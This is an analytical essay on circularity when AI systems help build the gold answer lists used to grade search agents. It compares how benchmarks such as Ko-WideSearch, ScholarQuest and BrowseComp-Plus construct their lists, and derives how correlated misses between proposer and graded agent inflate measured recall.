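# Circularity when AI systems help build the gold lists used to grade AI agents

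## Gold lists, recall and the circularity problem

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, open web pages and write up what it finds. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Many benchmarks have one answer per question, but others require every item that meets some condition, using evidence from anywhere on the web. The answer key is then called a gold list, and an agent's score depends on how much of the list it finds. AI systems often help write the gold list. If they overlook the same items as the agents being tested, those items are left off the list, so the agents lose no marks for missing them and their scores are too high.

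*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 questions from Google, gives as an example a request for all semiconductor companies with a price-to-earnings ratio under 20 and a presence in Southeast Asia. Someone writing the answer key for that request could get the ratios from a stock screener, at least for the exchanges it covers. Presence in Southeast Asia is harder to establish. An assembly plant in Penang presumably counts and a sales office in Singapore might, but the only trace of the office may be a line in an annual report in Japanese. No single page holds the finished list, and a researcher who searches until no new names turn up has learned only that those particular searches find no more. Gupta and colleagues note that an agent gets no signal that its search is complete and cannot distinguish "not found yet" from "does not exist", and the person writing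 the answer key has the same problem.

In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) blame the scattering of evidence across loosely connected pages and the lack of a principled rule for when to stop searching. In an example much smaller than the semiconductor one, they asked whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that there had never been a show, and another found a short series. A more systematic audit later found several series with substantially more episodes.

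Many list questions are easier than this. If a question names its source, such as the World Bank's figures for 2023, anyone can download the table and work out the complete answer. Several of the sample questions in *DeepSearchQA* are of this kind. It is harder to establish a complete answer when no such table exists.

### True recall and measured recall

Three sets are enough to state the problem. The true set, T, contains every item that correctly answers the question, whether or not anyone has found it. The gold list, G, contains the items that the benchmark counts as correct and complete when it grades an agent. A is the set of items in the graded agent's answer. Writing |X| for the number of items in X, and X ∩ Y for the items that X and Y share:

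- true recall = |A ∩ T| / |T|, the share of the true set that the agent finds
- measured recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|, the share of the gold list that the agent finds

Precision is the share of the agent's answer that is correct, |A ∩ T| / |A|. Nobody has T, so the benchmark has to use G here as well and reports |A ∩ G| / |A|. Many benchmarks then combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1. Leaderboards show only the versions of these scores measured against G.

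Suppose 50 semiconductor companies meet the condition, and the gold list contains 30 of them and no wrong entries. One agent submits 27 names, of which 24 are on the list, 2 are correct but missing from it, and 1 is wrong. Another agent submits 34 names, of which 21 are on the list, 12 are correct but missing from it, and 1 is wrong.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 24/30 = 80% | 21/30 = 70% |
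| True recall | 26/50 = 52% | 33/50 = 66% |
| Measured precision | 24/27 = 89% | 21/34 = 62% |
| True precision | 26/27 = 96% | 33/34 = 97% |

The first agent scores higher than the second on both measured scores but lower on both true ones. The second agent's twelve extra finds count as errors. Wu and colleagues complain that standard grading treats a correct item outside the list the same as a mistake, so a thorough agent can look like one that makes things up.

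The list's shortness does not by itself explain the first agent's inflated recall. If the agent had found 16 of the 20 unlisted companies, matching its rate on the listed ones, its true recall would also have been 80%, and a list of 30 would have measured it correctly. It found only 2 of them. The error in measured recall comes from the gap between the agent's rates on listed and unlisted companies, so it depends on whether the companies missing from the list are also the ones the agent tends to miss.

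### Why list builders turn to AI

Exhaustive search by people is slow. For *WideSearch*, a ByteDance benchmark in which every answer is a table, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed annotators on 100 of the 200 questions. The average question took 2.33 hours and 44 web pages, counting only the more accurate of the two people who worked on each question. The researchers also gave ten other people two questions each, with any tools they liked and no time limit. Working alone, these people got 20% of the tables entirely right. That standard is harsh, since some tables have thousands of cells and one wrong cell fails the whole table. Scored cell by cell, the same people reached an F1 of 82%. Still, one diligent person was evidently not enough, and the gold tables took several annotators and repeated rounds of searching and cross-checking. Jeong (2026) calls this kind of work prohibitive at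 scale when done by hand, and instead had an AI agent build the tables for *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean benchmark of 228 tables with the same design.

Human lists also miss items, even when experts compile them and aim to be exhaustive. Cochrane, a medical research organisation, publishes systematic reviews, each of which is meant to gather every eligible study on a clinical question. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes an AI workflow that reproduced and updated one issue of Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, but probably not all 50.

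*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) examined a language model's apparently wrong answers on a Wikipedia-based question-answering benchmark and found that some seemed correct but were missing from the gold list. The researchers then rebuilt the list by hand, drawing candidates from the original answers and the answers of every system they were testing.

An AI system in that role is a proposer. It suggests items for the gold list, and the people who build the list accept or reject them, a step called the human check. It is hard to object to any single addition, because each correct item that a proposer contributes brings G closer to T. Without the proposer, grading against the QUEST-LOFT list would have continued to mark good answers wrong.

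### The circle

A proposer returns the items that search agents find easily, perhaps the large semiconductor firms with English-language pages near the top of the search results. People check each name, confirm it is correct and accept it. They never see the obscure firms that the proposer missed, so those firms stay off the gold list. Someone then uses the list to grade another agent that runs on a similar model and possibly the same search engine. This agent also finds the large firms and misses the obscure ones, but it gets a high score because the list consists of what agents like it can find.

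Such a list can be incomplete even if every entry is correct and every human judgment is sound. Chang and Zhang (2026) show formally in *Multi-Agent Screening* that whenever people judge only what AI agents pass on to them, the judgments establish the agents' precision but only a lower bound on their recall, because nobody has looked at the rest. Circularity also requires that the agent proposing entries and the agent being graded find and miss the same items more often than chance would produce. Chang and Zhang take it as established that agents built on similar models err together. The size of the problem depends on how strongly this holds for search agents, which is an empirical question.

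In the extreme case, the proposer and the graded agent are the same system. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keyword. If the top ten documents that BM25 returns are declared correct, BM25 gets a perfect score for its top ten, whether or not those documents are relevant. Adding a human check fixes precision but not recall. If people remove the wrong items, the gold list becomes A ∩ T, where A is the agent's answer and T is the set of all correct items. Precision is then accurate, but the answer's measured recall is 100% whether T holds thirty items or three thousand.

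Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) warns of the same kind of loop. It also warns that when a model supplies the truth data, those data can't be used to measure performance above that model's own level. The paper is about models that judge items, whereas the models here suggest items for people to judge. The limit still applies to recall, because an agent that searches better than the proposer finds items that are not on the list and gets no credit for them.

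### Leakage and self-preference are different faults

Two better-known faults in AI benchmarks also make scores too high, and discussions easily run them together with this one.

The first is leakage, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) defines as a benchmark's own test examples entering a model's training data, so that the score reflects memory instead of ability. In one of the paper's examples, the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given an algebra question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. It answered the question and then wrote out the next test questions in order, with their options and correct answers. Leakage can also happen while search agents work, because they may come across the benchmark on the live web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades these encounters by how much they reveal, from search results that show only the benchmark's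 name or question numbers, to pages that repeat the question, to pages that give the answer.

A leaked answer key lets an agent score well without being able to find the items. In the circular case, the agent finds every item it gets credit for, but the list leaves out items it would have missed. Secrecy, the usual defence against leakage, doesn't fix this. Jeong sensibly releases the *Ko-WideSearch* data only on request, to keep the answers off the pages that agents search. But if the agent that built the tables overlooked a row that other agents also tend to overlook, that row is missing whether or not the tables are public.

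The other fault is self-preference in AI judges. Developers often have one language model grade another's output, and *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favour candidates from their own model family. A Qwen judge, for instance, gives a Qwen model's answers more support than judges from other families give the same answers. This preference affects how a judge compares answers, so grading against a gold list leaves less room for it. In *DeepSearchQA*, an AI judge only decides whether a name in the agent's answer means the same thing as a name on the list. If the list lacks the obscure companies, replacing that judge with a perfectly neutral one, or with exact string matching, would not add them.

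Dietz and colleagues likewise distinguish the three in their catalogue of ways AI-assisted evaluation goes wrong. But they use "circularity" for a related problem, in which an AI judge's verdicts influence the design or training of the system it will later judge.

### The same problem in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have faced a version of this problem since they began pooling. Their basic tool is the test collection, a fixed set of documents and queries with human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. For the first collections, in the 1960s, people judged every document for every query, which works only when collections are small. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed pooling in 1975 to get around this limit, and TREC, a workshop series that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, put the idea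 into practice.

A pool is the union of several systems' outputs. Assessors judge the items in the pool, and everything outside it counts as not relevant. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes TREC-8, a 1999 collection with 50 queries and about 525,000 documents. The organisers pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 system outputs, and assessors judged 86,830 documents in all, or roughly 1,700 per query. For each query, they therefore judged about one in every 300 documents in the collection.

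Pooling relies on the hope that enough good and varied systems will together find most of the relevant documents. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues explain in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (2007) that when this fails, the judged relevant documents are a non-random sample of the truly relevant ones, and the collection may rank some class of systems unfairly. They also report that Justin Zobel showed in 1998 that TREC's pools missed many relevant documents, so measured recall was probably too high in general. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues raised the problem again in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) after neural search models arrived, because pools built from keyword systems might lack documents that only the newer models would find.

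A gold list made from AI proposals and a human check is effectively a judged pool, but it has two disadvantages compared with TREC's pools. TREC used a fixed collection, so someone could in principle check the documents outside the pool, whereas the open web has no fixed boundary. TREC-8 also drew on 41 participating groups, some of which had people searching by hand, while an AI-built list may rest on one agent, or on several that share a model or a search engine. Buckley and colleagues warned that when the contributing systems are nearly alike, each finds what the others find. The standard test for bias, which removes one contributor's unique finds from the pool and rescores that contributor, then detects no bias even if it exists.

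## How AI-proposed items enter benchmark answer lists

How circular a gold list might be depends on who proposed the items, who checked them, who could add items that the proposer missed, and whether the proposer is later graded against the list. Published benchmarks differ on all four points, with answer keys ranging from those written entirely by an AI agent to those supplied by people or a commercial database.

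### Pooling the graded systems' answers

ScholarQA-CS2 applies TREC's pooling method to long written answers about computer science research. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, describe it in *AstaBench* as one of eleven benchmarks for AI research agents. Its 100 test questions come from users of OpenSciLM, a question-answering service for scientific literature. A quarter of an answer's score is for coverage, meaning how many of the necessary points it makes, so someone has to decide which points are necessary.

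For an earlier version of the test, two annotators chose the points by hand. Its creators worried that the points reflected the annotators' preferences and that developers could tailor their systems to them. Bragg and colleagues therefore took the points for each question from ten AI answers, eight from systems they were evaluating and two from language models without search, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge extracted the key points, labelled each one critical or merely valuable, and grouped points that meant the same thing. These groups form the answer key. The judge scores an answer 0, 1 or 2 on each group, and critical groups count double.

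The procedure has no step in which a person approves a point or adds one that all ten answers missed. If all ten overlook a well-known failed replication, for instance, an answer that reports it gets no credit for doing so.

To check the benchmark's overall scores, Bragg and colleagues asked experts to rank answers from three systems at a time. The benchmark's ranking of the systems agreed moderately with the experts' (a rank correlation of 0.47, or 0.80 without one system that the experts consistently disliked). But experts can agree with a benchmark about which of three answers is best even if all three lack the same point. When the researchers left a system's own answers out of the pool, the coverage score fell for some systems.

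A benchmark from Alibaba also pools items found by the graded systems, but here people check them and can add their own. In *Table-as-Search*, Lan, Henry and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 e-commerce questions to test a new search agent. A typical task is to find merchants that meet strict criteria and collect details such as contact addresses. The researchers considered it infeasible to list every qualifying merchant, so they combined the correct items found by their new agent, a baseline agent, expert annotators and commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research. Domain experts then verified the combined list, which can grow as the researchers evaluate more systems and verify what those find.

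Each question asks for a fixed number of merchants, 30 in one example, which makes an exhaustive answer list less necessary. The new agent reached an F1 of 55.9% on finding the right merchants, against 51.2% for Gemini Deep Research. Both had contributed to the list, so comparing them is fairer than comparing either with a system that had not. Such a system would be at a disadvantage until someone had checked the merchants it found.

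### Estimating the total from one agent's results

PaperFindingBench, another *AstaBench* test, has no gold list for most of its queries. The AI proposer affects only the denominator of recall.

The test has 333 queries, and Bragg and colleagues know the complete answer to 91 of them. Of these, 48 are for one particular paper, such as "the alpha-geometry paper". The other 43 specify metadata, such as papers from a 2024 conference that cite a given paper, so a program can list every match. The remaining 242 queries describe what the papers should be about, and nobody knows the full set of papers that match them.

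On those 242 queries, an LLM judges each paper an agent returns, so a relevant paper counts even if nobody had found it before. The thorough agent in the semiconductor example would have received credit for its twelve unlisted companies under this method. The LLM judges each paper using relevance criteria that an LLM wrote from the query and a passage of evidence that the agent must supply. People checked the criteria for a fifth of the queries and changed little.

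Calculating recall also requires the number of relevant papers that exist. Bragg and colleagues estimate this by running several variants of Asta Paper Finder, the institute's own literature-search agent, with a very lenient relevance threshold. They count the distinct papers returned and multiply that count by a factor between 2 and 10, using larger factors for smaller sets because they consider those less reliable. If the variants return 30 distinct papers and the factor is 4, the estimate is 120. An agent's recall is then the number of relevant papers among its first 120 results, divided by 120. Counting only the first 120 results keeps recall from exceeding 100%. The final score for the query is the harmonic mean of this recall and nDCG, a measure of how well the agent ranks relevant papers above irrelevant ones.

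*AstaBench* uses variants of Paper Finder to estimate that there are 120 relevant papers, and it also grades Paper Finder, so the grading is circular. If all the variants miss a large group of papers, the estimate may be too small even after the multiplication, and recall will be too high for every agent. The estimate can also be too large, particularly because a lenient threshold lets in irrelevant papers. If only 60 relevant papers exist, an agent that finds all of them gets a recall of 50%, because recall is measured against the estimate of 120. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for judging what share of the literature any of them finds.

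Bragg and colleagues looked for queries on which Paper Finder returned few or no papers that it considered perfectly relevant, although they knew or judged that relevant papers existed. They took the 48 single-paper queries from ones that Paper Finder had failed at some point. This makes the test harder for Paper Finder than a random sample of its users' queries would be. However, they also gave priority to queries on which Paper Finder found fewer good papers when they switched off one of its components, so its full design helps on those queries. On balance, the selection probably still puts Paper Finder at a disadvantage.

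### One agent writes the whole table

In *Ko-WideSearch*, an AI agent proposes everything, including the question. Jeong gives it a starting point, such as a TV season, a dynasty or an election. The agent designs a question about a set of items and fills in the gold table by searching the Korean web. The table must then pass three automated checks:

- A model without web access tries to reproduce the table from memory. Jeong rejects the table if the model recalls half the cells or more.
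- An independent agent sees only the question and lists the members of the set afresh. Its list must match the gold list with an F1 of at least 0.7.
- An agent looks up the attributes again, and Jeong drops any column in which fewer than 60% of the values agree. At least one column must survive.

Only the second of these checks concerns missing items. Jeong accepts or rejects the table based on the result, and the procedure has no step for adding the extra items the second agent finds.

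According to the technical appendix, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash built and verified the tables. The fresh listing always ran on a different model family from the builder, so that a model would not just agree with itself. This helps only to the extent that the two families miss different things. The twenty graded agents include GPT-5.4 itself and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from the same family as the other builder. The only human check was an audit in which a native speaker reviewed a sample of tables for missing members and other faults.

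GPT-5.4's F1 for finding the members of each set was 89.0%, behind several other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 94.6%. Any advantage it had from having built tables was too small to put it ahead of those models. However, the ranking can't reveal rows that the builders and all twenty agents missed.

A better reason to trust these tables is that Jeong prompts the builder to choose closed, finite sets with an authoritative complete list, usually of 8 to 40 members. For example, one table covers the elected heads of South Korea's 17 provinces and metropolitan cities in two elections, so it must have 34 rows, and a missing row would be easy to notice. A builder listing semiconductor companies has no comparable number to check against. An all-AI pipeline may well produce complete lists for officially bounded sets, but this success would not carry over to open-ended ones.

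### Searches, citations and AI judges

*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) automatically built gold lists for academic paper search, which is usually open-ended. The lists cover 1,111 computer science queries and together contain more than 49,000 distinct papers. Qwen3-Max, a language model from Alibaba, wrote the queries. To find candidate papers, the pipeline used a language model to reword each query ten times and collected the top ten results for each rewording from Google Search, the preprint server arXiv and Semantic Scholar. It also followed citations from the most promising papers, collecting everything they cited and up to 30 papers that cited them, and sometimes repeated this from the papers it reached.

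Several LLM judges scored the candidates based on their titles and abstracts, giving 0 for a mismatch, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a strict match. Only strict matches entered the gold list. Pan and colleagues kept queries with 5 to 200 strict matches.

Three experts with PhDs then rescored 450 query-paper pairs, 150 from each score. They confirmed 129 of the 150 papers the judges had called strict matches. Among the papers the judges had rejected, the experts found 12 strict matches in the 150 with a score of 1 and one in the 150 with a score of 0. Pan and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk of wrongly rejecting papers is mostly in borderline cases.

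That conclusion is doubtful because it depends on how many papers received each score. The pipeline can score up to 10,000 papers for one query. If 3,000 of them received a 0, an error rate of 1 in 150 would mean 20 missing papers, which is more than some of the gold lists contain. A single error in the sample is too little evidence to estimate a reliable rate or to dismiss the problem. The experts also saw only papers that the pipeline had found.

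None of the graded agents built the lists, but they search in much the same way as the AI systems that helped build them. Pan and colleagues compare three paper-search agents, PaSa, SPAR and PaperScout, all with access to search and citation links. They separately compare language models, giving each only two tools, one for searching and one for following citations. A relevant paper with unusual terminology and few links to well-known work is hard for both the list-building systems and the graded agents to find with these methods.

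The agents still miss most of the papers on the lists. PaperScout, the best of the three, found only 35% of them. Google Search, one of the sources for the lists, found about 10% when given only the original query. The pipeline evidently searched much more thoroughly than the systems it was meant to test, so the lists contain more than an ordinary search would find.

PhD researchers could add papers to the answer lists for ScholarQuest-100, a subset of 100 queries. They reviewed the answers and searched the benchmark's fixed collection of papers for omissions, trying different terminology and following citations from papers they had verified. They stopped working on a query only after a complete round produced no new strict matches and no changes to earlier judgments. GPT-5.6-Sol found 65% of the papers on these lists, the highest recall among the models tested.

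Pan is also the lead author of *PaperScout* (2026), which deals with incomplete lists differently. Three language models rate each paper an agent returns on a scale from 0 to 3, and *PaperScout* reports the average rating alongside recall. The ratings can give an agent credit for good papers outside the gold list, as PaperFindingBench does, but they don't change the recall figures or provide any information about relevant papers the agent missed.

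### Giving the proposer the answer

A proposer has an easier job if it knows the answer in advance. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions with short answers but no supporting web pages. Chen and colleagues wanted a list of evidence pages for each question so that they could measure how much of the evidence an agent retrieves. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, each question with its answer and told it to find pages supporting the clues in the question.

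For 124 questions, o3 gave no usable output. Chen and colleagues dropped another 137 because they could not download every page o3 cited, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen university students checked the remaining 1,005, marking the passages that justified each clue. If the pages were not enough to establish the answer, the students had to spend at least 20 minutes searching for more before giving up. Of the questions they checked, 830 passed, with an average of about six evidence pages each.

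The students could therefore add items, but only when o3's pages were not enough to answer the question. If the pages were enough, the instructions gave the students no reason to look for others that would have served equally well. The resulting list contains enough evidence to answer the question but may leave out much of the rest. This matters because Chen and colleagues use the list to calculate recall.

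The benchmark also grades o3 against the evidence list, for which o3 proposed pages. Agents search a fixed collection of about 100,000 pages, most of them distractors, and cite pages in their final answers. With the strongest search tool, 92% of o3's citations were on the list, more than for any other model. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, but only 83% of its citations were on the list. o3 cites fewer pages, so it may simply be more selective. It may also favour the kind of page it proposed for the list, while some of the GPT-5 citations counted as wrong may be good evidence that nobody labelled. GPT-5 had higher recall, retrieving 79% of the listed pages to o3's 73%, so any advantage o3 had was not decisive.

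The proposer also influenced which questions were kept. About a third of the original 1,266 were dropped, many because o3 and the students could not document the answer even though they had it. Those questions are presumably among the hardest for search agents, so the remaining set may be easier than the original benchmark. If so, accuracy scores would be higher too, even though accuracy doesn't depend on the evidence list.

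### Lists from people and databases

For *WideSearch*, Wong and colleagues had a human annotator compile each gold table through an exhaustive web search. They then tested language models without search tools on the questions and discarded any question that a model could answer completely from memory, a step that added nothing to the gold answers.

A later step could have added AI-found rows to the gold tables. A commercial search agent answered each remaining question, and human experts and the automatic grader scored its answer separately. If the two scores differed too much, the question and its gold table were sent back for revision. This was meant to make the automatic grader agree with people. But if the agent found a correct row that was missing from the table, an expert might accept it while the automatic grader marked it wrong, and the revision could then add it. The opportunity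 for this was limited because a person had compiled the table before the agent answered.

Gupta and colleagues do not describe using AI to propose items for *DeepSearchQA*. Expert annotators wrote the questions and answers, and three reviewers then researched each question without seeing the answer. If a reviewer's answer differed from the original, the team decided whether to correct the original, reject the reviewer's version or drop the question as ambiguous. A reviewer who found an extra item could therefore get it added to the list. The reviewers may still have missed some of the same items as search agents, especially if both used the same search engines.

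Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *QO-BENCH* (2026) has 785 questions about corporate events. A program computes the gold answers from event records that originate in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database, so they don't depend on anyone's web search. For example, one question asks which firms were buyers in merger or acquisition announcements in both 2012 and 2022, and the answer is Amgen and Carlyle. The graded systems have to work out the answers from a collection of about 23,000 news articles.

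Language models cannot add events to these answers, but they can remove them, which can create a mild form of circularity. An event counts only if all three LLM judges agree that an article in the collection reports it. Human experts checked 221 of the accepted matches and upheld 94% of them, but the sample included no rejected matches. If the judges miss an event that an article mentions only in passing, the event is left out of the gold answers, and a graded system that misses the same mention loses no marks.

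### The designs compared

The table runs roughly from the answer lists that depended most on AI proposers to those that depended least. A high position does not by itself mean that many items are missing. *Ko-WideSearch*, for example, comes first even though its closed sets make omissions less likely.

| Benchmark | Who proposes items | Who checks them | Who can add missed items | Is a proposer graded? |
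|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ko-WideSearch* | An AI agent | AI agents, plus a human spot-check | Nobody | Yes |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Ten AI systems | An LLM judge | Nobody | Yes |
| PaperFindingBench, 242 open queries | Paper Finder, for the estimated total only | An LLM judges each returned paper | Graded agents get credit for new papers, but the total stays fixed | Yes |
| *ScholarQuest*, full set | Search engines with AI rewordings, and citation links | LLM judges, plus a human audit | Nobody | No, but graded agents use similar methods |
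| *BrowseComp-Plus*, evidence pages | o3, given the answer | Students | Students, if o3's pages fall short | Yes |
| Merchant questions from Lan and colleagues | Graded agents and human experts | Human experts | Human experts and later agents | Yes |
| ScholarQuest-100 | As for the full set, plus PhD researchers | PhD researchers | PhD researchers | No, but graded models use similar methods |
| *WideSearch* | Human annotators | Human experts, using an agent's answer | Annotators, during revision | No |
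| *QO-Bench* | A commercial database | LLM judges, who can only exclude events | Nobody | No |
| *DeepSearchQA* | Human experts | Three human reviewers | The reviewers | No |

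## How a shared bias toward easy items raises measured recall

Several of these benchmarks grade agents against lists that similar agents helped write. A short calculation shows how far this raises measured recall.

### The covariance formula

In the simplest case, one proposer supplies the whole gold list, and human checkers accept every correct suggestion and reject every wrong one. For each item in the true set, let a be 1 if the graded agent finds it and 0 if not, and define g the same way for the proposer. Write E[x] for the average of x over the true set. Then E[a] is the agent's true recall, E[g] is the share of the true set that reaches the gold list, and E[ag] is the share that both systems find.

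Measured recall is therefore E[ag] / E[g]. The covariance of a and g, written Cov(a, g), is E[ag] − E[a]E[g]. It is positive if both systems find an item more often than they would if their finds were unrelated. Substituting it for E[ag] gives:

measured recall = E[ag] / E[g] = true recall + Cov(a, g) / E[g]

The last term is the error, and it is zero whenever the covariance is zero, however short the list. A list containing a random tenth of the true set therefore measures recall correctly on average, while one containing nine tenths overstates recall if the agent also misses the remaining tenth. An incomplete list inflates recall only when the agent is more likely to find the items on the list than the items missing from it. The error can also be negative if the agent is particularly good at finding what the proposer overlooks.

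If the two systems have the same true recall r, the error simplifies to their correlation times (1 − r). For example, if each system finds 62% of the items and their correlation is 0.5, the error is 0.5 × 38, or 19 percentage points.

### Easy and hard companies

Suppose a request like the earlier one for semiconductor companies has 100 correct answers. Sixty are easy, perhaps large firms with English-language websites, and a typical agent finds each with probability 0.9. The other forty are hard, and the agent finds each with probability 0.2. On average it finds 54 easy companies and 8 hard ones, so its true recall is 62%.

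If one typical agent proposes the gold list and another is graded against it, the list has 62 companies, again 54 easy and 8 hard. The graded agent finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50.2 companies in total, so its measured recall is 50.2/62, or 81%. The formula gives the same result. E[ag] is 0.502, the covariance is 0.502 − 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.118, and dividing by 0.62 gives an error of 19 points.

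Within each group in this example, whether one agent finds a company has no bearing on whether the other does. Their finds are correlated only because both agents do well on the same 60 companies. Using a proposer from a different developer would therefore not remove the error if that developer's agent also finds large firms more easily than small ones. If the two agents also share a search engine, their finds will probably be correlated within each group too, and the error will be larger.

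Adding proposers reduces the error in measured recall, but slowly. Three typical agents working independently find nearly all the easy companies and about half of the hard ones. Their combined list has 79 companies, and the graded agent's measured recall falls to 73%. With nine proposers it falls to 64%, close to the agent's true recall.

That improvement depends on every hard company having some chance of being found. Suppose instead that agents of this kind cannot find 20 of the 40, perhaps because the search engine does not index the pages that mention them, and that they find the other 20 with probability 0.4. True recall is still 62%, but the combined list can never exceed 80 companies, so measured recall stays at 77.5% or above however many proposers contribute. The benefit of adding proposers therefore depends heavily on how real agents' misses are distributed, which only experiments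 can establish.

### How the better agent can rank lower

A different agent, the even agent, finds each company with probability 0.65, whether the company is easy or hard to find. Its true recall is 65%, three points higher than the typical agent's. Because its success does not depend on difficulty, its covariance with any proposer is zero, so its measured recall is also 65%. In measured recall, it trails the typical agent by 16 points on the list from one typical proposer and by 8 on the list from three, and it moves ahead only on the list from nine.

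Two agents with similar habits would still rank in the correct order. An agent that finds 95% of the easy companies and 25% of the hard ones has a true recall of 67% and a measured recall of 86%, five points above the typical agent on both scores. A leaderboard of similar agents can thus rank them correctly while overstating how much each one finds. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulations of medical tests. An imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference between two tests only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not.

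The distortion also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Suppose the typical agent's developers are considering two upgrades. One raises its success on easy companies from 90% to 95%, which adds 3 points of true recall. The other raises its success on hard companies from 20% to 40%, which adds 8 points. On the list from one typical proposer, the first adds 4.4 points of measured recall and the second only 2.6, so developers who follow the benchmark would choose the worse upgrade.

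### Correct finds that count as errors

Precision suffers from an incomplete list even without dependence. If an agent submits only correct items, its true precision is 100%, and its measured precision is:

E[ag] / E[a] = E[g] + Cov(a, g) / E[a]

For the even agent the covariance is zero, so its measured precision equals the completeness of the list. Of the 65 correct companies it submits, about 40 are on the 62-company list and the other 25 are counted as mistakes, which gives a precision of 62%. Only about 12 of the typical agent's correct companies are counted as mistakes, so its measured precision is 81%. The typical agent therefore has a much higher measured F1, 81% against 63%, although the even agent's true F1 is slightly higher, 79% against 77%.

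Zhang and colleagues encountered this penalty with *QO-Bench*, their set of questions about corporate events. One of their systems uses a language model to extract events from every news article into a database, then queries the database. For one question about 2013, the gold answer is BGC and Nasdaq. The system also returned Trimble, which lowered its precision even though Trimble did announce and complete acquisitions that year. The system's database holds more than five times as many events as the gold answers draw on, largely because the researchers examined only 1,376 of 16,414 candidate events to limit the cost of judging. Among the systems that had to find their own evidence, this one had the highest recall, at 38%, but came third on F1.

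Unlisted events don't explain all of that drop. The F1 figures leave out questions for which a system returned nothing, which helps systems that often give no answer. One of the two systems that overtook it returned nothing on almost half the questions. Zhang and colleagues treat their precision figures as lower bounds and use recall as the main score. This avoids penalising systems for finding correct events that aren't on the list, but it doesn't correct any covariance error in recall.

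### A more complete list can give a worse estimate

Suppose that before any AI system contributes, people compile a short list of 30 companies, somehow drawn evenly from the true set. This human seed has 18 easy companies and 12 hard ones. The typical agent finds 16.2 of the easy ones and 2.4 of the hard ones, so its measured recall is 62%, which matches its true recall.

The builders, worried that 70 companies are missing, then add everything one typical proposer finds. The proposer contributes about 43 new companies, fewer than 6 of them hard. The list grows to about 73 companies, all of them correct, and the typical agent's measured recall rises to 73%. The list is more than twice as complete, but measured recall is now 11 points too high.

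A short seed does have more random error. For a single question like this one, recall measured on a random draw of 30 companies would typically be about 7 points above or below the agent's true recall. Over a hundred such questions, these errors mostly cancel, leaving an average error of less than a point. The 11-point error from the proposer is in the same direction every time, so adding questions does not reduce it.

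Nobody draws human seeds evenly, because annotators start with companies they have heard of and use the same search engines as everyone else. Suppose their 30 companies include 27 easy ones and only 3 hard ones. The typical agent then scores 83% on the seed alone, which is more inflated than its score on the list that an AI proposer wrote. Expanding the seed with the proposer's finds helps here, lowering the score to 79%, because even a typical proposer's additions include a larger share of hard companies than the seed did.

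Measured recall on the expanded list is a weighted average of the agent's recall on the seed and its recall on the additions. In the example, an even draw would put twelve hard companies in the seed. Adding one proposer's finds makes the estimate more accurate if the seed has five or fewer hard companies, and less accurate if it has six to twelve. List builders can't count the hard items because they don't know which ones are hard for agents. They can see that an agent finds 62% of the seed and 81% of the additions, but they need to know how people assembled the seed to judge which figure is closer to the agent's true recall.

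The table gives the typical agent's scores on each list, assuming it submits no wrong companies. The even agent's measured recall is 65% on every list.

| How people built the list | Companies | Share that are hard | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical proposer | 62 | 13% | 81% | 81% |
| Three typical proposers | 79 | 25% | 73% | 93% |
| Even human seed | 30 | 40% | 62% | 30% |
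| Even seed plus one proposer | 73 | 24% | 73% | 87% |
| Skewed human seed | 30 | 10% | 83% | 40% |
| Skewed seed plus one proposer | 67 | 16% | 79% | 86% |
| The full true set | 100 | 40% | 62% | 100% |

Of the incomplete lists, the even seed gives the most accurate measure of recall and the least accurate measure of precision. Adding correct items makes measured precision more accurate no matter who proposes them, so builders with an even seed would do best to measure recall on the seed and precision on the expanded list.

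### The same errors in medical testing

Medical researchers judge a diagnostic test partly by its sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test detects. Sensitivity is the same measure as recall. The people who have the disease are the true set, the new test is the graded agent, and the reference test used to decide who counts as ill takes the place of the gold list. Reference tests miss cases too, so researchers have had decades to study the consequences.

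*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that fits the covariance formula exactly. Blood culture detects about half of typhoid cases and gives no false alarms, so it resembles a half-complete gold list with no wrong entries. Suppose a new test truly detects 80% of cases. Measuring it against blood culture gives the correct 80% if the two tests' misses are unrelated, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with typhoid.

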